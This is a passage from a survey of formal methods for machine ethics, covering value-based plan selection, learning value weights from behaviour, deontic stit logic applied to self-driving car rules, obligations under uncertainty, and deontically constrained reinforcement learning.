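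The example is a team of robots collecting nuclear waste on a grid. Each robot has a protected zone of nine squares centred on itself. If two robots' zones do not overlap, one norm forbids either robot from making a move that would cause them to overlap by two or three squares. Suppose another robot is three squares to the east in the same row, and there are ten units of waste on the next square east, four to the north and one to the west. Moving east would make the zones overlap by three squares, so the robot goes north. The agents take turns, so each one knows what state its action will produce and doesn't need to predict what another agent will do at the same time.

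### When the two methods disagree

A threshold version of the pharmacy example shows how much filtering and ranking can differ. Suppose the robot's thresholds are 1 for privacy, 2 for good condition and 3 for safety, in the same order as its ranking, and that each plan's bad consequence scores 1 on the value it affects.

| Plan | Score and threshold | Filter | Ranking by arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
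| Garden | privacy: 1 against 1 | permitted | not chosen |
| Away from the crosswalk | safety: 1 against 3 | excluded | not chosen |
| Crosswalk and water | good condition: 1 against 2 | excluded | chosen |

The robot goes through the garden under the filter but through the water under the ranking, where the gain in safety outweighs getting wet. The filter excludes any plan with a consequence that is not good enough, whatever else the plan achieves. If crossing the garden scored 0, the filter would exclude all three plans and the user would get no medicine.

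Refusing to make trade-offs is sensible for a threshold that protects someone from serious harm, but much less so for one that keeps a robot out of a puddle. A designer could use a Dalmas to apply the filter to safety alone and let the robot's preferences decide between the garden and the water. None of these methods, as applied here, takes into account how badly the user needs the medicine, because fetching it is the robot's goal and not one of its values.

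### The designer's choices

A critic can object that the logic adds little, since the designer supplies both the labels and the ranking and the program only works out what follows. *Have a Break from Making Decisions, Have a MARS* (Badea, 2022) shows unusually clearly how much the designer decides. Its decision system, MARS, sorts values into strata, and a value in a higher stratum always takes priority over those below. Each action gets +1 for a value it promotes, –1 for one it demotes and 0 otherwise. The designer also chooses the rule for comparing totals.

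Badea applies MARS to the insulin dilemma with three values: Hal's life, Carla's life and property. Taking the insulin gets +1 for Hal's life and –1 for each of the other two values, and leaving it gets the opposite scores. A selfish Hal puts his own life in the top stratum and takes the insulin. An egalitarian Hal puts both lives there, and if the scores in each stratum are added up, the lives cancel out, so property decides and he leaves the insulin.

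Atkinson and Bench-Capon also ranked the two lives equally, but in their model a Hal with money should take the insulin and compensate Carla. Unlike their model, MARS includes a value for property and has no option to compensate. Even within MARS, the verdict depends on a single label. Badea allows fractional scores, so a designer might count Carla's life as half a point either way because she is only at risk, while Hal will certainly die without the insulin. Taking the insulin then scores +0.5 in the top stratum and leaving it scores –0.5, so the egalitarian Hal takes it.

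Badea regards the system as correct if it makes the decision its designers want, and reports that a suitable comparison rule lets it reproduce the results of several earlier systems. This flexibility helps identify which assumptions lead to a given verdict, but it also means that the verdict cannot be evidence for the assumptions. The best reply to this objection is that the assumptions are at least written down, so anyone who dislikes the verdict can find the label or ranking responsible.

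### Learning values from behaviour

Another reply is to learn the labels and the ranking from data. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) divides this into two tasks. The first is to learn what each value means in a particular setting, as a function, called the grounding, that scores how well a course of action serves that value. The second is to learn how much weight a particular agent gives each value.

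In the introductory example, a city route scores –1.8 for efficiency and –2.0 for sustainability, and a highway route scores –2.1 and –1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability, the city route totals –5.6 and the highway route –5.4. The driver therefore takes the highway, even though they care more about efficiency and the city route is quicker.

The method uses a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent's actions lead to next states with given probabilities and earn numerical rewards. Here each value has its own reward. The method rests on several assumptions:

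- Somebody has already named the relevant values.
- The agents agree on what each value means and differ only in their weights.
- The score of a course of action on a value is the sum of the scores of its steps.
- An agent's overall preference is a weighted sum of those scores, with no negative weights.
- Agents choose according to their values, and other considerations only break ties.

Observed choices alone are not enough to learn what a value means. If an agent always picks a over b and c, nobody can tell how it compares b with c. For the first task, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore assume access to experts who compare pairs of action sequences and state how much better one serves a given value. A neural network learns the scores from these comparisons. For the second task, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the predicted frequency of each action in each state matches the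 agent's.

They tested the method on two simulations. In Firefighters, which has 1,200 states, agents balance professionalism against proximity (saving as many lives as possible, even in dangerous conditions). In Roadworld, agents choose routes based on sustainability, comfort and efficiency, in a network of 714 road segments modelled on part of Shanghai. The table shows how often the learned functions ordered random pairs of action sequences or routes the same way as the true functions.

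| Result | Firefighters | Roadworld |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement using learned meanings and true weights | 98.7% to 99.5% | 100% |
| Agreement using learned meanings and learned weights | 99.2% to 99.6% | 95.0% to 99.8% |
| True weights recovered | yes, to within 0.002 | not always |

In Roadworld, one simulated agent gave sustainability a weight of 0, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The algorithm wrongly estimated these weights as 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447, but still reproduced the agent's behaviour perfectly. Fast roads in this network also use less fuel, so an agent that cares about fuel often takes the same route as one that only wants to arrive quickly. More observations of the same trips would not distinguish the two. The error could matter in a city where fast roads used more fuel, because routes chosen using the learned weights might be ones the agent would reject.

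The high agreement rates also come from favourable conditions. The simulated agents were built to satisfy the assumptions about weights and choices, and for the second task the algorithm had access to their complete decision rules instead of a sample of their behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real data about sequences of decisions. They acknowledge that people in a multicultural society may not share an understanding of values, and that biased data could link a value to the wrong features.

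Learning answers only part of the critic's objection. Somebody still has to name the values and choose which experts to copy. If the algorithm observed the selfish Hal, it would at best learn selfish weights, because it estimates what an agent values, not what the agent should value. A weighted sum also cannot represent a strict threshold, because even a very large weight on safety allows some risk, as Hal's thousandfold weight on Carla's life did.

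## Rules for self-driving cars in a logic of agency and obligation

The pharmacy robot model had only one agent, and its logic had no operator for obligation. Stit logic allows several agents, and the version in the philosopher John Horty's *Agency and Deontic Logic* (2001) also defines what each agent ought to do. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas applied Horty's version to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules that the company Mobileye proposed for self-driving cars. They wanted to find out what the rules imply, and to have a program check whether a car's controller has the obligations its designers intended.

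### Choices as sets of histories

Stit logic represents time as a tree of moments, each with a single past and a branching future. A history is one complete path through the tree, continuing forever, and H_m is the set of histories that pass through the moment m. Since a statement about the future can be true on one history and false on another, the logic evaluates formulas at a pair m/h of a moment and a history.

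An action is also a set of histories, namely those that are still possible once the agent has taken it. Take state q5 of the train example, where both trains are waiting at the tunnel. Looking only one step ahead, there are four histories:

| | W stays | W moves |
|---|---|---|
| E stays | both wait | W enters |
| E moves | E enters | crash |

E chooses a row and W chooses a column. Choices have to meet three conditions:

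- An agent's actions at m divide up H_m, so that each history belongs to exactly one action.
- Agents are independent. Whatever one agent does, every action of the others remains available, which is why each row crosses each column.
- An agent cannot choose now between two histories that only separate later.

Stit logic has two "sees to it that" operators. The "c" in the first, [α cstit: A], stands for the logician Brian Chellas. The formula is true at m/h if A is true on every history in the action α takes there. If E stays in q5, E sees to it that there is no crash at the next step. If E moves and W happens to stay, there is no crash either, but E has not seen to it, because moving could have led to a crash.

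By this definition, E also sees to it that two and two make four. The deliberative operator, [α dstit: A], rules this out by also requiring that A be false on at least one history in H_m. A statement true on every history in H_m is settled, so no agent can deliberately see to it. Despite its name, the operator does not refer to the agent's intentions or knowledge.

### What an agent ought to do

Horty's dominance ought builds obligations from these choices in five steps:

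1. Give every history a number, its value. All the agents share the same values, so their interests never conflict.
2. Compare sets of histories. A set Y is at least as good as a set Z if every history in Y has at least as high a value as every history in Z.
3. Compare α's actions separately for each combination of actions by the other agents. If S is the set of histories compatible with one such combination, K′ is at least as good as K when K′ ∩ S is at least as good as K ∩ S for every S. K′ dominates K if this is true and the reverse is not.
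4. Call an action optimal if no other action dominates it. An agent with finitely many actions always has at least one optimal action.
5. α ought to see to it that A, written ⊙[α cstit: A], if every optimal action guarantees A.

A well-known puzzle about co-operation shows how much depends on step 3. Ann and Bob each have a button, and the outcomes have the following values.

| | Bob pushes | Bob does not push |
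|---|---|---|
| Ann pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Ann does not push | 0 | 6 |

Ann does better by pushing if Bob pushes, and by not pushing if he doesn't. Neither action dominates the other, so both are optimal. Since only one of them guarantees that she pushes, she has no obligation to push, and for the same reason she has no obligation not to push. The same is true of Bob.

If we treat the pair as one agent with four actions, one for each cell of the table, nobody else is left to affect the outcome, so the action with the highest value dominates the rest. Ann and Bob together therefore ought to see to it that both push. This means the pair ought to see to it that Ann pushes, although Ann herself has no such obligation. If neither pushes, the pair violates its obligation even though Ann and Bob have each met all their individual ones. The section on the polluted lake discusses blame in such cases.

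The logic also has conditional obligations, written ⊙([α cstit: A]/B), which compare actions only on the histories where B is true. Ann ought to push on the condition that Bob pushes, and ought not to on the condition that he doesn't. Without a condition, she has no obligation either way, because dominance ignores how likely Bob is to push. The next section replaces dominance with expected value.

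Permission is the absence of a contrary obligation, so P[α cstit: A] means ¬⊙[α cstit: ¬A]. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas take this to mean that α can ensure A without violating any obligation, but their definition requires only that some optimal action leave A possible. Ann is therefore permitted to see to it that both buttons go down, because pushing is optimal and Bob might push too, even though she cannot ensure this alone.

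Yuko Murakami gave axioms for the dominance ought in 2004. Lyon and van Berkel (2024), in *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics*, report that these axioms are sound and complete, so they prove exactly the formulas that are true in every model. Murakami also showed that the logic is decidable, which means that an algorithm can determine whether any given formula is true in every model. Such algorithms can be slow, because the problem for several agents is NEXPTIME-complete even without obligations. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it always guessed correctly.

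Lyon and van Berkel provide a search procedure that returns either a proof of a formula or a model in which it is false. An agent could use this procedure to check whether it can still meet all its obligations together. Their language covers only a single moment, whereas a car's obligations extend over time. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore combine Horty's operators with CTL*, a standard temporal logic. In their formulas, □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", and X means "at the next moment".

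### The driving rules

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed RSS as an alternative to proving safety by test driving. They calculated that showing a fatality rate of one per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles, and that any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Instead they turned a principle of law, the duty to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others, into five rules:

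1. Do not run into the back of another car.
2. Do not change lanes by cutting in recklessly.
3. Do not take the right of way; let others give it to you.
4. Take extra care where you cannot see far.
5. Prevent an accident whenever you can do so without causing a different one.

Equations make the rules precise. For the first rule, the rear car must keep a distance of at least

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / 2b – v_f² / 2B

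or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it may accelerate during that time, b is the least it will brake afterwards, and B is the hardest the front car will brake. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, with ρ = 1 second and a, b and B equal to 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The rear car then needs 20 + 1 + 60.5 – 25 = 56.5 metres. If it had to allow for a front car that could stop dead, it would need 81.5.

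Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these parameters, because they determine what a driver may assume about other drivers. They prove that if every car on a multi-lane road responds to danger as the equations require, there are no collisions.

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas leave out the equations and formalise the rules as a planner would use them when deciding whether to change lanes or turn. They omit rules 4 and 5 as too vague. They also add a sixth rule, that a car need not wait forever for a perfect gap before changing lanes. They take this rule from a passage where Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn against over-cautious driving.

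In Horty's logic, an obligation holds at a moment only if every optimal action guarantees what it requires, and the values of the histories determine which actions are optimal. Formalising a rule therefore means writing a statement that the values in a well-designed car should make true, rather than imposing the rule directly.

### Two ways of not hitting the car ahead

Let φ mean that the car α collides with the car ahead. The rule against hitting someone from behind has two plausible readings:

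- ⊙[α cstit: ¬φ]: α ought to see to it that there is no collision.
- ⊙[α cstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]]: α ought to see to it that it does not deliberately bring about a collision. In stit logic, this is an obligation to refrain.

When a collision has become unavoidable, the obligation to avoid it no longer holds, because no action guarantees ¬φ. The obligation to refrain from bringing it about still holds, but trivially, since no agent can deliberately bring about what is already settled.

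The readings also differ over a long drive, when no single action can guarantee that there will be no collision. The obligation to avoid a collision therefore does not hold at almost any moment. The obligation to refrain requires only that no optimal action make a collision certain. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas suggest that a lower-level controller, which makes decisions more often, could then keep the car safe.

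Refraining is a very low standard for a driver. A tailgating car meets it as long as the driver ahead might not brake, just as E meets it by moving in q5, because W might stay. The RSS distance equation is meant to prevent this kind of risk-taking.

### Who goes first

The right-of-way rule is harder to formalise. Let p mean that α proceeds through the junction. In a naive version, α ought to see to it that α does not proceed unless everybody else gives way, i.e. that either p is false or everybody else gives way.

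Shea-Blymyer and Abbas prove that if α ought to ensure "A or B" and A is impossible, then α ought to ensure B. Every history in an optimal action makes A or B true, and none makes A true, so they all make B true. Suppose α ought to ensure that either it does not proceed or everybody else gives way, but it skids on a wet road and cannot stop. Then "α does not proceed" is impossible, so α ought to ensure that everybody else gives way, even though that is not in its control.

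They replace the naive version with ⊙[α cstit: □(¬g → ¬p)], where g means that α has the right of way. The new formula means that α ought to see to it that it never proceeds without the right of way. But "if not g, then not p" is logically equivalent to "g or not p", so the same proof shows that, under the new version, a skidding car ought to see to it that it has the right of way.

Both versions are somewhat better than they look. The proof assumes that the original obligation holds, which means that every optimal action guarantees "A or B". A skidding car that cannot make the others yield has no action that guarantees this, so the rule does not apply to it, just as the obligation to avoid a collision does not apply when one is unavoidable. An obligation to refrain from taking the right of way would still apply during the skid, but it would also let a car enter a junction on the chance that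 others will brake.

If every car waits for the right of way, traffic stops. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add a group obligation, under which all the cars together ought to see to it that one of them has the right of way. As with the buttons, it does not follow that any particular car ought to yield. They leave to future work how a group's obligations affect its members. For junctions, RSS does specify who must yield, by giving some routes priority over others. A car on a priority route must still brake for one that is stuck in the junction if it has enough distance to do so.

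### From an obligation to a permission

The sixth rule, on assertive driving, changed from an obligation to a permission between two versions of the work. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2020) states that a car that wants to change lanes ought to refrain from waiting for a perfect gap. The permission in the 2021 version holds if, given that the car wants to change lanes, at least one optimal action does not deliberately guarantee that the car waits for the right of way. Neither assertive nor cautious driving then violates the rule.

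The permission is the better reading, since a rule against blocking traffic shouldn't forbid a driver from being patient. But combined with the right-of-way rule, it permits almost nothing. If every optimal action guarantees that the car never proceeds without the right of way, the most the car can do is set off as soon as it has the right of way.

The 2020 paper tries to show that a single model can satisfy both rules. But in its model, every optimal action contains a history on which the car proceeds without the right of way. By the definition of the dominance ought, one such history makes the right-of-way obligation false, so the model does not satisfy both rules. The 2021 version omits this argument.

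### Does RSS allow cars to facilitate accidents?

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's main finding is that RSS, as they read it, does not oblige a car to refrain from facilitating accidents between other cars. They argue this because they take RSS to hold a car responsible only for accidents in which it is itself involved. In one of their examples, a driver brakes repeatedly, the car behind has to do the same, and a third car runs into the second. In another, a driver cuts across two lanes and startles somebody into a collision.

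Let φ now stand for an accident between two other cars. Their argument uses an equivalence from Horty's book:

[α dstit: ¬[α dstit: ¬[α dstit: φ]]] ≡ [α dstit: φ]

The left side means that α refrains from refraining from φ, and the right side means that α sees to φ. To see why they are equivalent, suppose that some of α's actions guarantee the accident and others do not. α sees to the accident if it takes a guaranteeing action and refrains if it takes any other, so to refrain from refraining it must take a guaranteeing action. If none or all of its actions guarantee the accident, both sides are false. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that RSS in effect allows cars to facilitate accidents and needs refinement.

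The equivalence is correct, but none of the RSS rules appears in it. It converts "α may refrain from refraining" into "α may do it", so the conclusion depends on whether RSS allows α to refrain from refraining. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas cite as evidence two remarks by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues about "star-shape calculations". Those remarks are about computation. A car can calculate separately how each nearby car restricts its movement and then obey the strictest limits, and the definitions ensure that these limits never contradict each other. Neither remark implies that accidents between other cars are acceptable.

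Other parts of the proposal suggest the opposite. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say they aim for a car never to be part of the cause of an accident. They also formalise rule 5, which Shea-Blymyer and Abbas omitted as too vague. Under this rule, if another driver's mistake is about to cause a collision, the car must take evasive action if it can still respond properly to everyone else on the road. Mobileye's *responsibility sensitive safety* gives the example of a car that must swerve into the next lane to avoid an object, provided this would not cause a different collision.

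The formula doesn't fit the examples either. [α dstit: φ] is true only if α's action makes the accident certain, whatever the other drivers do. Repeated braking does not make a pile-up certain, because the drivers behind can keep their distance. Facilitating an accident means making it possible or more likely, and this logic has no operator for that. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas assume that the accident is one that α can facilitate, and then read "sees to it that" as "facilitates".

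The finding therefore comes from the formalisation rather than the rules, though there is a real concern behind it. The RSS equations let a front car brake at any rate up to B, even without a reason. If the third car was following too closely, RSS holds it responsible, and the driver who braked for no reason has broken none of the equations. Such an accident can happen only if someone else makes a mistake, since the proof excludes collisions when everyone complies. Most people would still partly blame the first driver. This is a fair criticism of RSS, but it comes from thinking about traffic and doesn't depend on the logic.

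### Obligations over time

An obligation about the next moment might seem to persist when that moment arrives. Formally, the pattern would be

⊙[α cstit: Xφ] → X⊙[α cstit: φ]

This is invalid, as an example in the 2020 paper shows. A car behind a slower one can either stay in its lane or pull out into oncoming traffic. Staying has the higher value, so the car ought to see to it that it is in its own lane at the next moment. Suppose it pulls out anyway. At the next moment it is in the wrong lane, and no action can put it in the right one at that same moment, so the old obligation is gone. Remaining in the wrong lane leads to a crash, so the values produce a new obligation to return within two time steps. The necessity reading of "ought" could not produce useful guidance like this after a violation.

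The pattern becomes valid if the agent acts optimally. With a* meaning that α's current action is optimal, it reads

⊙[α cstit: Xφ] ∧ a* → X⊙[α cstit: φ]

That the obligation carries over after an optimal action is less useful than it looks, because α can no longer violate it. Every optimal action guarantees that φ will be true at the next moment. Once α has taken one, φ is true on every history that remains, so nothing α does next can make it false.

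People worry about the obligations that remain after a failure. Someone who ought to visit a sick relative today or tomorrow, and stays at home today, presumably ought to go tomorrow. This doesn't follow in Horty's logic, because by tomorrow some other action may have a higher value. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas can derive it only in models that meet an extra condition, which comes close to assuming the conclusion: if the agent has ruled out the first option and can still ensure the second, every optimal action must ensure the second.

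### How the model checker works

A stit model is an infinite tree, but engineers usually describe a controller as a finite automaton. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas connect the two with the stit automaton, a transition system in which an action can have several results and each transition has a numerical weight. A function combines the weights along an infinite run into a single value. For example, if each weight is the time left before a collision, the value of a run could be the smallest weight along it, so the best runs would be those with the longest minimum time to collision.

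To check whether a car in a given state ought to see to it that A, their algorithm goes through four steps:

1. For each available action, build a version of the automaton in which the car has to take that action first.
2. Find the highest and lowest values that a run of this version can have.
3. Discard any action whose highest value is below the lowest value of another action. Treat the remaining actions as optimal.
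4. Use an existing model checker to test whether every run that starts with one of the remaining actions satisfies A. The obligation holds if they all do.

The running time is O(2σ(|T| + c + |T| · 2^|φ|)), where σ is the largest number of moves out of any state, |T| is the size of the automaton, c is the running time of step 2, and |φ| is the length of the temporal formula in A. The time thus grows exponentially with the length of the formula but only in proportion to the size of the automaton if σ is fixed and step 2 is fast. Conditional obligations take longer because the program has to follow every possible run for the number of steps the condition covers, τ, which can multiply the time by σ^τ.

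Step 3 does not match Horty's definition when the model includes other agents' choices. Suppose that yielding is worth 10 if the other driver is careful and 3 if the other driver is reckless, and that not yielding is worth 8 and 1 respectively. Yielding is better in both cases, so under Horty's definition it dominates and the car ought to yield. The algorithm instead compares the range from 3 to 10 with the range from 1 to 8. Because the ranges overlap, it keeps both actions and finds no obligation.

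The published proof does not account for this because it treats dominance as a comparison of whole ranges. The algorithm may keep actions that it should discard, but it never discards an optimal one, so any unconditional obligation it reports is genuine. But it can miss obligations, and since a permission is the absence of an obligation, it can also report permissions that the car does not have.

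### The highway controller

Shea-Blymyer and Abbas tested their program on a controller that Alain Girault designed in 2004 for cars joining and leaving a highway. In their first model, the car can crash from every state except the one in which it has given up trying to enter. Their second model includes another car and lets the controlled car refuse to yield. Only one crash remains in this model, and it happens only if the controlled car refuses to yield and the other car drives aggressively. They then changed the weights in the second model so that refusing to yield became optimal.

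| Statement | Original | Second version | Second version, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car ought never to crash | fails | fails at the start | not reported |
| The car ought not to crash at the next step | fails | holds where the car could refuse to yield | fails |
| The car may leave the highway early | holds | fails after a polite merge | not reported |
| The car may drive assertively | holds trivially | fails | holds |
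| The car may drive aggressively | fails | fails | holds |

The original car has no obligation to avoid crashes, because another car might hit it whatever it does. This holds even on condition that no crash ever happens, since the car's optimal actions still include histories with a crash. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas conclude that avoiding crashes is a task for the group. RSS handles this difficulty by letting each driver assume that others behave within reasonable limits. In the logic, making such an assumption requires changing the model, as the second version does by removing most of the crashes.

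The permission to leave early is meant for an ambulance. In the original model, the ambulance has this permission even though it cannot guarantee that it will reach the exit, since any of its actions might end in a crash. The permission is weak in the same sense as Ann's permission to see to it that both buttons go down. In the second version, the weights make careful cruising the only optimal action, so the ambulance loses the permission even though it may need to leave early.

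The last two rows are the most disappointing, because the sixth rule was supposed to distinguish assertive driving, which is acceptable, from aggressive driving, which is not. In the original model, it does so only because the car always waits for the right of way from the tested state, so its waiting is settled and cannot be deliberate. In the second version, both permissions fail under the first set of weights and both hold under the new ones. The new weights also remove the obligation not to crash at the next step.

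These checks establish whether a car has an obligation, which depends on how its designers have weighted its options, but not whether the car will meet that obligation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) models the cars' continuous motion in the theorem prover KeYmaera X and proves that cars obeying the RSS rules do not collide. The proof also applies to the Python code compiled from the model, but it covers only motion along the road, not lane changes.

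## The flooded mine and the learning robot: obligations under uncertainty

Ten miners are trapped together in either shaft A or shaft B of a mine, and floodwater is coming. The rescuers don't know which shaft, and they have enough sandbags to block only one. If they block the right shaft, everyone lives. If they block the wrong one, all the water runs into the other and everyone drowns. If they block neither, both shafts half fill and only the lowest miner drowns. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, take it as obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither.

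| Action | Saved if miners are in A | Saved if miners are in B | Expected number saved at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The dominance ought from the traffic rules does not yield this verdict. Blocking A saves one more miner than blocking neither if the miners are in A, and nine fewer if they are in B. The same is true of blocking B with the shafts reversed, and each blocking action saves more miners than the other in one case. No action dominates any other, so all three are optimal. Since an agent ought to do only what every optimal action guarantees, the rescuers have no obligation to leave both shafts open.

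The miners' position is settled before the rescuers choose, but that comparison treats it as still open. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, distinguish an objective ought, which compares actions given the actual facts, from a subjective ought, which ranks one action over another only if it does at least as well in every situation the agent cannot rule out. If the miners are in A, the rescuers objectively ought to block A, and if they are in B, B. The rescuers therefore know that they objectively ought to block one of the shafts, which is what they should not do. Under the subjective ought, blocking A, blocking B and blocking neither are all optimal again. In *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, an agent betting on a hidden coin likewise knows that it objectively ought to gamble but has no subjective obligation to.

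Expected value determines the best choice. If p is the probability that the miners are in shaft A, blocking A saves 10p miners on average, blocking B saves 10(1 – p), and blocking neither saves nine. Blocking a shaft is better than blocking neither only when the miners are more than 90% likely to be in it.

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen add a third ought of this kind, based on the agent's own beliefs. Suppose an anaesthetist reads on a chart that a patient has an empty stomach, gives the anaesthetic, and the patient dies because the chart was wrong. She caused the death, but she did what she ought to have done given what she justifiably believed.

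### If they are in shaft A

The puzzle also creates a problem for ordinary reasoning. If the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A. If they are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. The miners are in one or the other, so it seems to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts. Kolodny and MacFarlane avoid the contradiction by denying that modus ponens, the rule that "if p then q" and "p" together give "q", is always valid. They argue that most everyday uses of it remain legitimate.

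A less drastic answer is that "ought" depends on a body of information, and that "if" temporarily adds to it. Wolfgang Schwarz suggests ranking possible worlds by the expected value of the act performed in them rather than by the outcome. At even odds, a world in which the rescuers block the right shaft by luck has a value of 5, so it ranks below any world in which they block neither. If the rescuers suppose that the miners are in A, blocking A ranks highest under the same method.

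Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, builds this sort of calculation into a logic called Deontic Action Model Logic. A model has a set of possible worlds, a relation recording which worlds each agent cannot tell apart, and a number for each world that measures how desirable it is. For the mine, the logic works as follows:

1. There are six worlds, one for each combination of a shaft (A or B) and a number of survivors (10, 9 or 0). The number of survivors is also the world's desirability.
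2. Each action keeps only the worlds it could lead to. Blocking A keeps "in A, 10 saved" and "in B, 0 saved", and blocking neither keeps the two worlds with nine survivors.
3. The agent averages the desirability of the worlds that remain and that it cannot tell apart. The averages are 5, 5 and 9.
4. The formula O_i(U, α | φ) means that agent i ought to do α, out of the set of actions U, under the condition φ. It is true if φ holds after α and no other action in U has a higher average.

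When the condition is trivially true, the rescuers ought to block neither shaft. A more specific condition doesn't narrow the averages, which still cover all the worlds. So "The rescuers ought to block A under the condition that the miners are in A" is false, because blocking A still averages 5. To get the conditional advice, a modeller must first add an action by which the rescuers learn where the miners are.

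Cignarale's second example is about sharing information. Alice has to choose a drug for a patient. The first drug nearly always works, except in people with a certain allergy, for whom it never works. The second works 40% of the time for everyone. Alice doesn't know whether the patient has the allergy, so for her the first drug has an expected value of 50 and the second 40. Her colleague Bethany knows that the patient is allergic. If Bethany tells Alice, the first drug's expected value drops to 0 and Alice ought to give the second.

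Cignarale derives an obligation for Bethany to speak only because the formula includes the condition that Alice should know about the allergy. The expected value is 20 whether Bethany speaks or not, because before Alice chooses, Bethany considers two worlds possible, one for each drug, with values of 0 and 40. If Bethany predicted what Alice would do, she would compare 40 for speaking with 0 for silence and have a much better reason to speak.

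Cignarale also proves a completeness theorem, as Murakami did for the dominance ought. The proof translates each formula about obligation into one without the operator O. It treats "this action has the highest average" as a basic statement, so the theorem doesn't cover the arithmetic. For example, one can't derive from the axioms that nine is more than the average of ten and zero, which has to be calculated in the model.

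One of the translation rules is also wrong as printed. It makes O(α | not-φ) equivalent to "α is possible and O(α | φ) is false". When α is blocking A, the left side is always false because blocking A is not obligatory under any condition, but the right side is true wherever blocking A is possible. The rule is correct if the right side also requires α to have the highest average.

### Policies and the duties of a learning agent

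Unlike the rescuers, who choose once, a robot may choose thousands of times, and each choice affects the next. The usual model for this is the Markov decision process (MDP), which the method for learning values from behaviour also used. An MDP has a set of states, including a starting state, the actions available in each state, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a leads from state s to state s′, and a reward R(s) for each state. Labels record which propositions are true in each state.

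A policy π picks one action for each state. Once the policy is fixed, only chance is left, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a transition system with probabilities and no choices. The value of a state s under the policy is

V_π(s) = E[R(s_0) + γR(s_1) + γ²R(s_2) + …]

where s_0 is s, E is the average over everything that could happen, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy gives every state the highest value it can have. In reinforcement learning, a program looks for such a policy by trying actions and observing the rewards.

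*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024) uses the example of a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high wind. Each move has a 70% chance of succeeding, and otherwise the drone slips in one of the other three directions. The drone gets 10 points at the hospital and loses one point everywhere else, so the optimal policy takes the shortest route, which crosses a children's playground.

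To say what such an agent ought to do, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use a logic they call Expected Act Utilitarianism (EAU). They unroll the MDP into the branching tree of stit logic. The starting state becomes the first moment, and every later visit to a state becomes a new moment, so a drone that returns to the same square three times passes through three moments. Actions are again sets of histories, and the value of a history is its discounted sum of rewards. The quality of an action K at a moment m is then

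Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) × max Q(K′)

where the sum runs over the moments m′ that K can lead to, and K′ ranges over the actions available there. Where no further choice matters, the quality is simply the average value of the histories in K. The agent ought to see to it that A, written ⊗[α cstit: A], if every action with the highest quality guarantees A.

In Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's small example, K1 leads for certain to a second choice between actions worth 7.0 and 6.8, so its quality is 7.0. K2 has a quality of 7.5, so the agent ought to bring about whatever K2 guarantees. If the better option after K1 were worth 10 instead, K1 would be optimal, but the agent would still have no obligation to bring about that option's result, because K1 alone leaves the worse option open. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore add a strategic ought, which requires what every optimal strategy guarantees when the agent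 follows it throughout.

A learning agent thus has a strategic obligation if the Markov chain produced by its optimal policy satisfies the formula that expresses the obligation. The formula can include a probability, such as "avoid the playground with a probability of at least 0.75". The paper's program took 21 to 25 seconds to check obligations of this form on a 50,000-state model of a cart balancing a pole, in the cases listed.

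Under this definition, the drone has no obligation to avoid the playground, because its optimal policy determines its obligations and that policy hardly ever avoids the playground. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas nevertheless call ethical obligations non-negotiable, so they keep the rewards as they are and change the policy until it satisfies the formula. Their best method adjusts the policy towards safety whenever the probability of avoiding the playground is below 0.75, and towards reward otherwise. That probability ends up close to 0.75, and the drone's expected reward falls from 142 to almost 120.

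They also tried a shield, a filter that blocks forbidden moves while the agent explores. In 24 random grid worlds, an agent that learned only from rewards behind a shield never had to learn its rule, and it followed the rule less than 20% of the time on average once they removed the shield.

### Maximising reward within a constraint

Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, generalize the drone's problem to finding the highest-value policy among all those that satisfy a deontic constraint. Their example is a home care robot that should finish its tasks quickly but also respect the custom that breakfast follows the shower.

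This arrangement involves two value functions. The explicit one comes from the reward R and represents the agent's mission. The implicit one comes from a second reward, which Makarova and Abbas call R_d. In EAU, an agent's duty is whatever its optimal actions guarantee, so a duty that does not follow from R must come from some other reward. The robot meets its duty by maximising R_d, and among the policies that do this, it should pick the one that is best for its mission.

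Nobody writes R_d down, and it may not exist in the usual form. Other researchers have proved that step-by-step rewards cannot express some requirements in a related temporal logic, and Makarova and Abbas suspect that the same is true of theirs. If so, the designer would have to assign values to whole histories, and the criterion for deciding which histories are good would be the rule that the values were supposed to explain. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge this circularity. Their algorithm uses the rule as a filter and does not use the theory that duties come from values.

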